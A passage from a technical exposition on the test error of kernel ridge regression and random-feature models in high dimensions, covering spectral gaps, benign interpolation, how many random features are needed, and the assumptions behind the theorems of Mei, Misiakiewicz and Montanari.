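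A spectral gap makes the formula simpler. Suppose

T/s_m ≪ n ≪ T/s_{m+1}.

Then the first m factors tend to 1 and the rest tend to 0. Kernel ridge regression becomes a projection onto the first m eigenfunctions, and its test error is the mean square of the target's component along the remaining eigenfunctions. (The condition printed after the theorem has s_{m+1} where the lower bound on n needs s_m, but a later assumption in the paper gives it correctly.) On the sphere, if the first m eigenfunctions are those of degree at most ℓ, the two bounds are of order d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and the projection gives the staircase. Any λ between 0 and T gives the same limit, because varying λ over this range changes γ by at most a factor of two.

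The mechanism also holds for some non-spherical data. *Learning between the peaks* considers data whose coordinates have unequal variances and finds that, when the variances differ only mildly, the extra ridge is the sum of the high-degree terms in the kernel's power series.

### ReLU in 50 dimensions

Take ReLU features with unlimited width, d = 50, n = 354 (which is d^1.5) and λ = 0. Dividing the kernel's total weight in each degree by the number of harmonics gives the eigenvalues

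s(1) = 0.25/50 = 0.005 and s(2) = 0.0796/1,274 ≈ 0.0000625.

Everything beyond degree 1 has total weight T = μ⋆² ≈ 0.0908. With λ = 0 this is the whole penalty, so γ/n = 0.0908/354 ≈ 0.000257. The factors are

degree 1: 0.005/(0.005 + 0.000257) ≈ 0.95,

degree 2: 0.0000625/(0.0000625 + 0.000257) ≈ 0.20.

The staircase would have 1 and 0 here. The gap condition explains the difference, since T/s(1) is about 18 and T/s(2) about 1,450. The sample size is nearly twenty times the lower bound but only about a quarter of the upper one, so the linear part is close to its limit and the quadratic part is not. (These numbers use Hermite coefficients from the large-d limit. A more precise equation for the effective ridge changes both factors by less than 0.01.)

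Raising d while keeping n = d^1.5 shows how slowly the step sharpens:

| d | n | Degree-1 factor | Degree-2 factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 354 | 0.951 | 0.196 |
| 500 | 11,180 | 0.984 | 0.073 |
| 5,000 | 353,553 | 0.995 | 0.024 |
| 50,000 | 11,180,340 | 0.998 | 0.008 |

The factors' distances from 1 and from 0 both shrink like 1/√d. The quadratic factor falls below 0.01 only when the inputs have about 30,000 coordinates and the sample contains about five million inputs.

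Even with an explicit ridge of λ = T, the largest value the theorem allows, the penalty only doubles, and the factors become 0.91 and 0.11.

The extra ridge also falls as n grows. In this example, 88% of T comes from the quadratic harmonics, which the regression mostly fails to fit. Once n is well above 1,274, the quadratic harmonics belong in the top part and T falls to 0.0113. At n = d^2.5, about 17,700 samples, the quadratic factor is 0.99 and the factor for degree four, the next nonzero degree for plain ReLU, is 0.03.

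### Why fitting the noise does little harm

At λ = 0 the fitted function passes through every noisy label, yet noise enters the error formula only through the vanishing correction. The splitting of the kernel matrix explains why.

Write e_i for the part of the label y_i that the first m eigenfunctions leave over. It consists of the noise and the target's part beyond m. To interpolate, the fitted function must include a further piece Δ with Δ(x_i) = e_i. Because R is close to T·I, that piece is approximately

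Δ(x) = Σ_i (e_i/T) · R(x, x_i),

where R(x, x_i) = Σ_{j>m} s_j ψ_j(x)ψ_j(x_i) extends the remainder to an arbitrary input x. At x = x_i the i-th term equals e_i, since R(x_i, x_i) is T. At a fresh input every R(x, x_i) is small. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the result as a smooth function with spikes: the smooth part makes the predictions, and the narrow spikes at the training points absorb the noise.

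We can calculate how much noise remains between the spikes. In the ReLU example R(x, x_i) is typically a fortieth of T at a fresh input, and the 354 terms have random signs, so together they amount to about √354/40, or 0.46, of the noise's standard deviation. Squared, that is 21% of its variance. The general expression for this share is

n · Σ_{j>m} s_j² / (Σ_{j>m} s_j)².

The inverse of the ratio of sums is an effective number of small eigenfunctions, about 1,660 here. When that number is far larger than n, the share is small because the regression can match the n leftover values with a tiny amount of each function. The share is at most n·s_{m+1}/T, so the condition that makes R resemble the identity also makes the spikes harmless.

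Noise also reaches the predictions through the first m coefficients, as in any regression with m unknowns. The share of the noise variance that enters this way is at most about m/n, or 14% here, and shrinkage lowers it to 13%. In total, about a third of the noise variance reaches the predictions at d = 50. With n = d^1.5, this total falls to 4% at d = 5,000 and 1% at d = 50,000.

For the fourth-degree target in 50 dimensions, the shrinkage formula alone gives an error of 0.46 at n = 354, well below the plateau of 0.6. The unfitted part of the target also acts as label noise and adds nearly 0.2, which brings the total slightly above the plateau. The agreement with the staircase is partly luck, because the two finite-size effects happen to offset each other here.

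When there is a spectral gap, the error at λ = 0 converges to the lower bound that Mei and colleagues prove for every kernel method, so a positive ridge penalty can improve on interpolation by at most a vanishing amount.

Interpolation is harmless only for some kernels. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give sufficient conditions for the noise contribution to vanish as n grows while the eigenvalues stay fixed. The number of eigenvalues above the effective ridge must be much smaller than n, and the effective number of those below it must be much larger than n. If s_j falls like j^(−α) with α > 1, both numbers are of order n and the conditions fail. They hold for the slower decay s_j = 1/(j (log j)^β) with β > 1, but only by logarithmic factors. They hold by a much wider margin for high-dimensional data on the sphere, because each degree has about d times as many harmonics as the one before.

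### What classical rates give instead

Mei and colleagues compare their theorem with a classical fixed-dimension bound by Caponnetto and De Vito for targets whose kernel penalty Σ_j c_j²/s_j is at most r². In simplified form it is

worst-case error ≤ C(d) · r² · (log n / n)^(b/(b+1)),

where b > 1 describes how fast the eigenvalues decay and C(d) is a constant that depends on the dimension. Such results usually rest on power laws for the kernel's eigenvalues (the capacity condition) and for the target's coefficients (the source condition). Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, put the power law on the data's covariance instead and derive the eigenvalues from it.

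The bound does not specify the constant C(d) and requires a strictly positive ridge, whereas the theorem, which treats each target separately, gives exact constants and includes λ = 0. The difference is large in high dimension. With ReLU and d = 50, a linear target of variance 1 has r² = 200, a quadratic one 16,000 and a fourth-degree harmonic about 44 million, so the bound gives little information about the error on the fourth-degree target until n is enormous. At n = 354, the theorem gives an error approximately equal to that target's whole variance.

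The target may also lie outside the kernel's function space, which contains only functions with a finite penalty. If the kernel is continuous, all of these functions are too, so the space excludes a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a plane. The theorem still applies to such a target if it is a combination of eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues, but its high-degree components remain in the error.

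In 2020, Jacot and co-authors derived a very similar formula for individual targets, also for a positive ridge. According to Mei and colleagues, their derivation relies on a universality assumption whose validity is unclear in specific cases. Mei and colleagues' proof replaces that assumption with conditions that one can check for a given kernel and data distribution.

In exchange, the classical theory covers cases that the theorem leaves out. When eigenvalues fall like j^(−α), the ratio T/s_{m+1} is of order m. The theorem requires n to be well above m and well below this ratio, which is impossible, so the theorem does not apply to the standard setting of classical rates. Those rates also describe how fast the error goes to zero at fixed dimension, and they come with proofs that no method does better over the whole class. The theorem determines the error only up to a vanishing fraction of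 the total variance. If a target lies almost entirely in the first m eigenfunctions, the theorem shows that the error is close to zero, but not whether ten times more data would reduce it tenfold or only by half.

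## How many random features are enough

A model that one can actually run has finitely many neurons. It uses the random kernel H_N instead of its average H, and its predictions are combinations of only N features. Mei and colleagues cover this case with a joint theorem for n and N. Write c_j for the target's coefficient on the eigenfunction ψ_j. When n and N differ by at least a small power of d,

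test error ≈ Σ_{j>m} c_j² if N is much larger than n,

test error ≈ Σ_{j>M} c_j² if N is much smaller than n.

The cut-off m is the same as for kernel regression and satisfies T/s_m ≪ n ≪ T/s_{m+1}, where T is again the sum of the small eigenvalues. The cut-off M satisfies the same condition with N in place of n. The error therefore equals that of the full kernel when N is much larger than n. When N is much smaller than n, the error equals that of the best weighted sum of the N features, and more data cannot lower it.

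The random-feature theorem requires a spectral gap, but the theorem for the kernel alone does not. Mei and colleagues expect that without a gap the formula would be wrong mainly for targets with large components close to the cut-off.

On the sphere and the hypercube the cut-offs fall between polynomial degrees. If n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and N between d^L and d^(L+1), the model fits the target up to degree ℓ or L, whichever is smaller. For the fourth-degree target in 50 dimensions, 10,000 samples and 300 neurons give a predicted error of 0.6, because 300 neurons are enough only for the linear part. So do 300 samples and 10,000 neurons. To reach the next plateau, at 0.2, both numbers must be well past 1,274. (The 2021 preprint prints the wrong range for N in this result, and the 2022 version corrects it.)

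### Why samples and neurons are nearly interchangeable

A random feature σ(x; θ) depends on an input and on a weight vector, and it expands in both at once:

σ(x; θ) = Σ_j √s_j ψ_j(x) φ_j(θ).

The φ_j are orthonormal functions of the weights, just as the ψ_j are orthonormal functions of the inputs. The φ_j are the eigenfunctions of a second kernel, U(θ, θ′), which is the average of σ(x; θ)σ(x; θ′) over inputs x. H and U have the same eigenvalues.

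For a small example, let x and θ each have two coordinates equal to +1 or −1. Then

max(⟨w, x⟩, 0) with w = θ equals ½ (1 + x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + x₁x₂θ₁θ₂),

as one can check by trying the cases in which two, one or none of the coordinates agree. Exchanging x and θ changes nothing.

The feature values form a table with n rows, one for each training input, and N columns, one for each neuron. The rows sample the functions ψ_j at n random inputs, and the columns sample the functions φ_j at N random weights. Learning a component ψ_j requires distinguishing it from the other eigenfunctions using n samples and constructing it from N neurons.

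With weights a_i = φ_j(θ_i)/√s_j, the average of a_i σ(x; θ_i) over infinitely many neurons is exactly ψ_j(x). With N neurons, the average has a random error whose variance is about 1/(N s_j) times the sum of all the eigenvalues. Better weights can cancel the contribution of the large eigenvalues, which reduces the variance to about T/(N s_j). The neurons can therefore approximate ψ_j accurately only if N is much larger than T/s_j, the same threshold that n has to pass for ψ_j to be identifiable from the samples.

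The symmetry between samples and neurons is incomplete, because noise affects only the samples. The permitted ridge also differs. λ can be up to order T when N is much larger than n, and up to order (n/N)·T when n is much larger than N, because the squared errors are then summed over many more samples than there are coefficients.

At moderate dimension the two limits also give somewhat different errors. For plain ReLU with d = 50, as before, the best fit with 354 neurons and unlimited data misses a share (T/N)/(s_j + T/N) of each component's variance, which is 5% for the linear part and 80% for the quadratic part. The error on the fourth-degree target is about 0.54. With 354 samples and unlimited neurons the error is higher, slightly above 0.6, because the unfitted part of the target acts as label noise when the data are limited.

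### How far above n

By the theorem, the error is close to the kernel's once N is somewhat above n, for example N = n^(1+δ) for a small δ > 0. Adding more neurons then changes the error little. The model does not overfit, even with many more coefficients than samples, because the small eigenvalues add the same extra ridge T as in the kernel limit.

That extra ridge is also why N should be larger than n. With N neurons, the remainder R that supplies the ridge depends on the random weights as well as the inputs. When the small eigenfunctions far outnumber the samples, the eigenvalues of R lie between T(1 − √(n/N))² and T(1 + √(n/N))², by the Marchenko–Pastur law. This range narrows around T only as N/n grows. At N = n, the lower end of the range is zero, so some directions get no extra ridge.

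A fixed multiple of n therefore leaves a gap. Mei and Montanari had proved this for the proportional regime, and Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, extended the calculation to n and N that grow like any common power of d. They treat data on the sphere and targets whose high-degree coefficients are random. If the common power lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) and the ridge goes to 0, their formula simplifies to

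test error = ‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖² + (‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖² + τ²) / (r − 1),

where r is the larger of n and N divided by the smaller. The added term is the gap. It stays the same when n and N change places, and it shrinks only as r grows.

The table gives the gap as a percentage of ‖P_{>ℓ} f⋆‖² + τ². The last column comes from the same formula with a ridge of λ = T.

| N/n | Eigenvalues of the random remainder, divided by T | Gap without ridge | Gap with λ = T |
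|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | unbounded | 17% |
| 2 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 100% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.31 to 2.09 | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 11% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 1% | 0.2% |

For 10,000 samples, N = n^1.25 gives 100,000 neurons and a gap of 11% without a ridge. Reducing the gap to 1% takes about a million neurons. Reducing it with an explicit ridge takes much less computation. In the limit, the ridge does not increase the error, because the model still fits the low-degree components completely. At finite size, the ridge shrinks them slightly.

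Hu and colleagues also measured the test error as N grew, with d fixed at 100 and n at 12,500. They used a target with a quadratic and a cubic part, and averaged 100 trials for each N. The error peaked at N = n, then fell towards the kernel's error and levelled off there. The squared length of the coefficient vector also peaked at N = n, then fell and levelled off. The error follows the classical U-shaped curve when plotted against this squared length instead of N, so the size of the coefficients describes the model's complexity better than their number does.

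Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari summarise their results with the rule of thumb that the error with n samples and N neurons is about the larger of two errors: the error with n samples and unlimited neurons, and the error with N neurons and unlimited samples. The rule can fail when the ridge is too small and n is close to the number of harmonics of some degree. The kernel's error can then peak, and a model with far fewer neurons than samples may do better. The smaller model cannot represent those harmonics, so it misses that part of the target, but it also avoids most of the noise that the kernel absorbs in fitting that part.

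The rule N = n^(1+δ) is sufficient but often not necessary. By Mei and colleagues' theorem for the sphere, the random-feature and kernel errors agree to leading order if n and N lie between the same two powers of d, although their abstract describes the random-feature error as larger whenever N is at most n^(1−δ). For example, with plain ReLU, d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and N = 10,000, both n and N are well above the 1,000 linear harmonics and well below the 500,499 quadratic ones, so both allow only a linear fit. With a tenth as many neurons as samples, the two errors differ by 11% without a ridge, and the features miss about 3.5% of the variance of the linear part.

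Random features save no work once N exceeds n, because filling the n × n table of H_N takes about n²N operations, while solving the exact kernel problem takes about n³. Someone who knows where the spectral gap lies can choose N below n and keep most of the accuracy. Without that knowledge, N somewhat above n is the safe choice.

### A grid of sample sizes and widths

The earlier simulation with the fourth-degree target in 50 dimensions shows most of these effects together. Mei and colleagues plotted the error as a colour map over their grid of n and N, with log n/log d on one axis and log N/log d on the other.

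On the map, the error peaks along the diagonal N ≈ n. This happens even though the labels contain no noise, because the part of the target that the model cannot fit acts like noise. (In the formula for the gap, the added term stays positive when τ² = 0.) The map looks symmetric about this diagonal, and away from it the error falls in the expected steps as the smaller of n and N increases.

For a fixed n, the error is close to its lowest value once N exceeds n by a factor of a small power of n. Mei and colleagues also plotted the error against n with N = n^α. When α is below 1, the number of neurons limits performance, and each step occurs at a larger n. With N = √n, for example, the theorem puts the quadratic step near n = 1,274², or about 1.6 million samples, compared with about 1,274 for the kernel.

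### Why about √n features can also suffice

That prediction seems to conflict with a result of Rudi and Rosasco (2016), who proved in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* that about √n·log n random features are enough to match the accuracy of kernel ridge regression. Their theorem assumes bounded features, bounded labels and a target with a finite kernel penalty Σ_j c_j²/s_j. The test error is then at most of order 1/√n, and no method has a better worst-case rate under these assumptions alone. Ignoring logarithmic factors, training time falls from about n³ to n², and memory from n² to n√n.

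Before this, the main guarantee was a bound by Rahimi and Recht of order 1/√N + 1/√n, which reaches order 1/√n only when N is at least of order n. This resembles the rule N ≈ n but rests on different assumptions. As Mei and colleagues point out, the bound requires every coefficient a_i to be bounded by a constant, so the sum of the a_i² is at most of order N. In the setting Mei and colleagues study, that sum is typically of order nN.

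The choice of ridge explains how √n features can be enough. In the notation used here, Rudi and Rosasco set λ = √n, which makes the penalty per sample 1/√n. This penalty mostly removes the contribution of eigenfunctions with eigenvalues far below 1/√n. The eigenvalues have a finite sum, so at most about √n of them can exceed 1/√n, and a little more than √n neurons can represent their eigenfunctions. The joint theorem restricts λ to at most order T when N is much larger than n. With such a small ridge, many more eigenfunctions can contribute to the kernel regression, and matching it may take many more neurons.

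A large ridge also reduces accuracy on a given target, but a worst-case rate at fixed dimension does not measure by how much. For example, with plain ReLU, d = 1,000, n = d^2.5 (about 32 million samples) and a quadratic target of variance 1, the kernel with no ridge fits the target almost completely. A model with √n·log n random features (about 97,000) leaves most of the target unfitted, because it has fewer than a fifth as many neurons as there are quadratic harmonics.

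The guarantee still holds because its error bound is very large. In simplified form, the bound is C(d)·r²/√n for targets with kernel penalty at most r². For this target, r² is about 6.3 million and √n is about 5,600, so even with C(d) = 1 the bound is over a thousand times the target's variance. With that C(d), the bound falls below the variance only when √n exceeds 6.3 million. At that sample size, √n·log n features far outnumber the 500,499 quadratic harmonics, and the joint theorem also predicts a good fit.

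The two results are therefore compatible. Rudi and Rosasco give a worst-case rate at fixed d, while Mei and colleagues give the error for one target as d grows. Caponnetto and De Vito's bound for kernels differs from the work of Mei and colleagues in the same way. Mei and colleagues regard considering one target rather than the worst case as the main difference between their result and Rudi and Rosasco's.

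Even at fixed dimension, √n features are not always enough for the best rate. Rudi and Rosasco also derived faster rates for kernels with quickly decaying eigenvalues and for smoother targets. When the eigenvalues decay extremely fast and the target has no smoothness beyond a finite penalty, the error falls like 1/n, but their bound requires about n features. Sampling the features according to the data distribution can greatly reduce that number, although their construction requires estimating certain quantities first.

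They had no lower bound on the number of features, so they tested their predictions numerically, using a spline kernel on [0, 1] and 1,000 to 10,000 samples. For each sample size n, they counted the features needed to come within 5% of the exact kernel's error. Over 100 repetitions, the counts agreed with the theory to within one standard deviation. The inputs were one-dimensional, so the experiment supports the fixed-dimension rates but does not test the large-d regime. In *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024) later determined the smallest number of features that achieves the optimal rate when the eigenvalues follow a power law.

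## The conditions the theorems need, and where they fail

The theorems of Mei and colleagues rest on assumptions about the shape of the eigenfunctions, how fast the eigenvalues decay, and the diagonal of the kernel matrix. Each assumption concerns a sequence of problems indexed by d, so its constants must not depend on d. When the inputs are uniformly distributed on the sphere or the hypercube, the assumptions reduce to a few conditions on the activation. For other data they can fail, even with ordinary kernels.

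### Eigenfunctions without rare, large values

The first assumption is hypercontractivity. Take the first u eigenfunctions, where u is at least the cut-off m and usually far above it. For every fixed q there must be a constant C such that every combination h of these functions satisfies

(E|h|^(2q))^(1/(2q)) ≤ C · (E h²)^(1/2),

where E is the average over inputs. High moments give more weight to large values, so the inequality limits how much of a function's mean square can come from a few inputs. If h is constant on a set of probability p and zero elsewhere, its fourth-moment norm is p^(−1/4) times its second-moment norm. For p = 1/10,000 that is a factor of 10. With random features, the functions φ_j of the weights must satisfy the same inequality.

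Polynomials of bounded degree on the hypercube satisfy it, and for the fourth moment there is a short proof by induction on the number of coordinates. The claim is that E f⁴ ≤ 9^ℓ (E f²)² for every polynomial f of degree ℓ. Write f = x_d g + h, where neither g nor h involves the last coordinate x_d, and g has degree at most ℓ − 1. Since x_d is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the odd terms average to zero, and

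E f⁴ = E g⁴ + 6 E g²h² + E h⁴, while E f² = E g² + E h².

The middle term is at most 6√(E g⁴ · E h⁴). Applying the claim to g and h, which have one coordinate fewer, gives

E f⁴ ≤ 9^ℓ [(E g²)²/9 + 2 E g² E h² + (E h²)²] ≤ 9^ℓ (E f²)².

For a polynomial of degree ℓ, the fourth-moment norm is therefore at most 3^(ℓ/2) times the second-moment norm, a factor of 3 for quadratics and 9 for degree four. Mei and colleagues cite theorems of William Beckner that give the general factor (q − 1)^(ℓ/2) for the q-th moment, on both the sphere and the hypercube. The factor depends on the degree but not on d. At high degrees the ratio of norms can be much larger. The function that equals 1 at a single corner of the hypercube and 0 elsewhere has degree d, and for d = 50 its ratio is about 5,800.

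The proof of the kernel theorem uses hypercontractivity in three places. One is to show that ΨᵀΨ ≈ nI, meaning that the first m eigenfunctions are nearly orthogonal over the sample. Each row of Ψ lists their values at one input and has mean squared length m. A single very long row would spoil the approximation. Hypercontractivity bounds the largest squared length among the n rows by about n^(1/q)·m, and the step works if this bound is much smaller than n. For m = n^0.9, this requires q above 10, and hence moments of order above 20.

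The proof also uses the inequality to bound the off-diagonal entries of the remainder R, because the largest of n² entries must not be much larger than a typical one. This step applies the inequality to whole combinations such as Σ_j s_j ψ_j(x_i) ψ_j(x), so checking each eigenfunction separately would not be enough.

The third use concerns the part of the target beyond the first m coefficients, which acts as noise when the regression estimates those coefficients. Its effect depends on the average of the product of its square and ψ_j². To separate the two factors, Mei and colleagues bound this average using a moment of order 2 + η of the target and a moment of order (4 + 2η)/η of ψ_j. With η = 0.1, the latter is the 42nd moment. This bound is why their error term contains a moment of the target slightly above the second.

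The assumption fails when an eigenfunction is nonzero only on a set that becomes rarer as d grows. Suppose the data include a yes/no attribute present with probability p = 1/d², and the kernel has an eigenfunction that equals d where the attribute is present and 0 elsewhere. Its mean square is 1, but the ratio of its L⁴ norm to its L² norm is √d. With n = d^1.5 samples, the expected number of training inputs with the attribute is 1/√d. The training set therefore usually contains no such inputs and provides no information about this eigenfunction's coefficient. Yet if the eigenvalue is large, the shrinkage formula predicts almost complete recovery of the coefficient.

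### A long tail of small eigenvalues

The second assumption concerns the eigenvalues beyond u:

(Σ_{j>u} s_j)² / Σ_{j>u} s_j² ≥ max(n, N)^(2+δ), for some fixed δ > 0.

The left side is the effective number of small eigenfunctions, counted beyond u instead of m. For kernel regression, n replaces max(n, N). The inequality must then also hold with s_j² in place of s_j, because the test error involves a second matrix built from squared eigenvalues.

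The exponent 2 comes from the crude bound for the far tail. The squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to about n² Σ_{j>u} s_j², which must be small compared with (Σ_{j>u} s_j)².

On the sphere, u can include all harmonics up to degree 2ℓ + 1 when n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1). The tail then contains at least order d^(2ℓ+2) functions, which is more than n². For example, when d = 50 and n = 354, u covers degrees 0 to 3, which contain 23,375 functions in total. If the activation has a degree-four part, the effective number of the tail is at least about 290,000, compared with about 125,000 for n².

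Power laws pass only if u is very large. For s_j = j^(−α) with α > 1, replacing the sums by integrals gives

(Σ_{j>u} s_j)² / Σ_{j>u} s_j² ≈ u · (2α − 1)/(α − 1)².

This is 3u for α = 2, so u must be of order max(n, N)^(2+δ). With 10,000 samples, that means more than 33 million eigenfunctions. Mei and colleagues mention that power laws meet the eigenvalue condition with such a u, but all combinations of those u functions must then also satisfy hypercontractivity.

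In a fixed dimension, combinations of the leading eigenfunctions usually fail the theorems' moment condition, which requires their fourth-moment norm to be at most a constant multiple of their second-moment norm. For example, if inputs are spread evenly on a circle, the eigenfunctions of a rotation-invariant kernel are sines and cosines. The ratio of the two norms is only 1.11 for a single wave. But the sum 1 + 2cos t + 2cos 2t + …, taken over the frequencies of the first u eigenfunctions, has a sharp peak at t = 0. Its ratio is about (2u/3)^(1/4), which is 9 for u = 10,000 and grows like √n when u is of order n². The condition fails even for smooth kernels on a circle or an interval, the standard examples of classical theory.

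Geometric eigenvalues s_j = q^j, with q between 0 and 1, fail the eigenvalue condition for every u. Summing the two series gives

[q^(2u+2)/(1 − q)²] / [q^(2u+2)/(1 − q²)] = (1 + q)/(1 − q).

When the eigenvalues decay geometrically with ratio q, the effective number in the tail is 19 for q = 0.9 and 199 for q = 0.99, wherever the tail begins. A Gaussian kernel on one-dimensional Gaussian inputs has eigenvalues of this kind. Its tail is never close to a multiple of the identity, because a few eigenfunctions always dominate it. An interpolating fit therefore cannot spread the noise over a large number of eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues.

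### A gap between learned and unlearned components

The random-feature theorem also needs a spectral gap. When N is larger than n, the precise condition is

T/s_m ≤ n^(1−δ) and n^(1+δ) ≤ T/s_{m+1}, where T = Σ_{j>m} s_j.

The lower bound on n makes the first m eigenvalues large compared with the extra ridge, so the regression recovers the corresponding components almost completely. The upper bound makes the remainder of the kernel matrix close to diagonal.

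The sphere has a gap between whole powers of d because its eigenvalues come in large groups. With ReLU and the cut-off after degree 1, the two limits on n, T/s(1) and T/s(2), differ by a factor of about 1.57d, which is about 80 for d = 50 and almost 8,000 for d = 5,000. A cut-off inside a group is useless, since s_m and s_{m+1} would be equal and no n could be far above one limit and far below the other. The theorem therefore does not cover sample sizes close to the number of harmonics of some degree.

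Eigenvalues that decay as a power law have no gap. For s_j = j^(−2) and m = 100, the first limit is about 99.5 and the second about 101.5, so n would have to be far above 99.5 and far below 101.5 at once. Choosing a larger m doesn't help, because when s_j = j^(−α) the ratio of neighbouring eigenvalues, (1 + 1/m)^α, approaches 1 as m grows.

The kernel ridge theorem drops the lower limit T/s_m but still requires m ≤ n^(1−δ). Mei and colleagues call this requirement mild and write that they know of no interesting counterexample. The power-law spectra of classical theory are one. The theorem needs n to be far above m and far below T/s_{m+1}, which is impossible for a power law because T/s_{m+1} is only of order m. An exponent close to 1 does not help. With α = 1.01 the ratio is about 100m, but the theorem needs a gap that grows as a power of n, and 100 is a constant.

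The lower bound for general kernel methods is more robust because it doesn't require m ≤ n^(1−δ). For a power law, m can therefore be somewhat larger than n. If the eigenfunctions satisfy the other conditions, the bound then shows that no kernel method learns anything substantial beyond roughly the first n^(1+δ) components.

### Equal diagonal entries

The diagonal entries R_ii of the remainder, one for each of the n training inputs, must all differ from their mean T by at most a vanishing fraction of T. For kernel regression, Σ_{j>m} s_j² ψ_j(x_i)² must also be nearly the same at every training input. The random-feature theorem requires the same of R and of the corresponding sum over the weights.

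The proof replaces R by T times the identity. Hypercontractivity and the eigenvalue conditions remove the off-diagonal part of R, but the remaining diagonal entries may differ, so the proof also needs a condition that keeps them all close to T.

Mei and colleagues describe the assumption as a kind of symmetry, in which most inputs are roughly equivalent. On the sphere the symmetry is exact, because a rotation can carry any input to any other without changing the kernel. On the hypercube, flipping the signs of some coordinates does the same.

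The condition fails when inputs have two very different lengths. Suppose the directions are uniform, half the inputs have length √d, the other half have length 3√d, and the features are ReLU. Since max(u, 0) triples when u triples, the entries R_ii are proportional to squared length. With the cut-off after the linear part, they are 0.091 for the short inputs and 0.817 for the long ones, while T is 0.454. No single extra ridge describes this regression. With λ = 0, it approximately divides each squared error by R_ii, so the short inputs get nine times the weight of the long ones.

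Small variations in length are harmless in high dimension. If the coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, the squared length divided by d has standard deviation √(2/d) around 1. With n = d^1.5 inputs, the largest squared length typically exceeds the mean by about 65% when d = 50 (354 inputs), but by only about 9% when d = 5,000. Unequal diagonal entries also have to be handled in later work on inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

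An appendix to the preprint by Mei and colleagues contains a version of the kernel theorem that requires a spectral gap but has a much weaker condition on the diagonal. The entries need only stay below their mean times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. The weaker condition makes sense because, with a gap, the regression keeps the large components and drops the small ones even if the extra ridge is several times too large for some samples. Inputs that each have one of two lengths satisfy this condition, but inputs with heavy-tailed lengths may not. For example, if the probability that the squared length exceeds t times its mean falls like t^(−2), the largest of n entries is of order √n times the mean.

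### What the activation must satisfy

For the sphere and the hypercube, Mei and colleagues translate the general assumptions into conditions on σ. Suppose n lies between d^a and d^(a+1), and N lies between d^b and d^(b+1), where a and b are whole numbers. Let ℓ be the larger of a and b.

If σ does not change with d, its Hermite coefficients μ_0, …, μ_ℓ must all be non-zero. Plain ReLU, which misses the odd degrees from 3 on, passes only while n and N are both below d³. The hyperbolic tangent fails at every size, since it is an odd function and all its even coefficients vanish, including μ_0. As with ReLU, a generic shift repairs this. (The paper also phrases the condition as a non-zero average of σ times every polynomial of degree at most ℓ. No activation satisfies that version once ℓ is at least 1, because some polynomial is always orthogonal to σ. The condition on Hermite coefficients is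 the one to check.)

If σ can change with d, its low-degree coefficients can shrink as d grows. The squared coefficient of degree k only has to be at least of order d^(−(ℓ−k)), which keeps its eigenvalue at least of order d^(−ℓ). For ℓ = 2, the squared linear coefficient can shrink by a factor of d before its eigenvalue falls below those of the quadratic part.

The activation also must not be a polynomial of degree 2ℓ + 1 or less, which guarantees the long tail of small eigenvalues. For n and N between d and d², this rules out cubic activations. The rule is stricter than the general theorem requires when n and N are below d^1.5, because a cubic activation has about d³/6 eigenfunctions of degree 3, and these form a long enough tail.

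The hypercube result also needs the eigenvalues of the highest degrees to be small. An activation that changes sign whenever one coordinate of x flips can equal the product of all d coordinates of x times the product of all d coordinates of the weight vector. A single neuron then represents a polynomial of degree d, and the staircase in low degrees no longer describes the model. Mei and colleagues verify the condition for activations with enough well-behaved derivatives. Their proof does not cover ReLU, because of its corner, but they expect the condition to hold much more widely.

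### Keeping samples and neurons apart

The separation of n and N is a further restriction on random features. Suppose N is the larger. The table H_N is an average of N independent contributions, one per neuron, and it is close to H only if no single neuron contributes too much. The theorem controls this through the 2k-th moment of the part of the activation beyond u, where k must be large enough that

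n^(1+2δ) · N^(1/k − 1) · log N → 0.

The required moment gets higher as N gets closer to n. It is the sixth for N = n², the twelfth for N = n^1.25 and the twenty-fourth for N = n^1.1. ReLU grows slowly enough to have bounded moments of every order. The activation exp(u²/8) has a finite mean square under the Gaussian distribution but an infinite fourth moment, so the theorem does not apply to it for any n and N.

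Mei and colleagues attribute the exact form of the separation, N ≥ n^(1+δ), mainly to their method of proof. Some separation is unavoidable, because the random-feature error stays above the kernel's when N/n is fixed.

### How fair a model the gap is

Mei and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a gap is restrictive, but argue that it can still be a good model of more general situations. This is because they expect a missing gap to matter only for targets with large components close to the cut-off. Their kernel theorem supports this when few eigenvalues lie near the effective ridge, because nearly all the shrinkage factors are then close to 0 or 1.

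For power laws the argument is much weaker, because a large share of what the regression could learn lies close to the cut-off. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove an error formula that needs no gap. For s_j = j^(−2) and no explicit ridge, their equation for the effective ridge implies that the regression keeps between a third and two thirds of the coefficient for about 0.45n eigenfunctions. On the sphere, when n is between whole powers of d, the corresponding number is zero in the limit.

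Noise is a more serious problem because it affects every target, even one that lies entirely in the first few eigenfunctions. For s_j = j^(−α), the same formula gives the interpolating fit a noise contribution of about (α − 1)τ², which doesn't shrink as n grows. For α = 2 this is the full noise variance. The contribution vanishes when the spectrum has a gap, so a model with a gap would wrongly suggest that interpolation is harmless for power-law spectra.

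Assuming a spectral gap is reasonable for high-dimensional data without preferred directions, but it describes slowly and smoothly decaying spectra poorly. Random-feature models can also be analysed without a gap. The formula of Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz covers power-law spectra, under its own concentration assumptions.

The other conditions have proved harder to remove. Misiakiewicz and Saeed still split the eigenfunctions at some index m. They require those below m to concentrate well and the rest to contribute a nearly fixed diagonal matrix. They need the split because high-degree eigenfunctions usually have heavy tails. Cheng and Montanari, in deriving an earlier formula, assumed strong concentration for all the features together, which excludes most nonlinear kernels on the sphere.

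## Test error when samples, neurons and dimension grow in proportion

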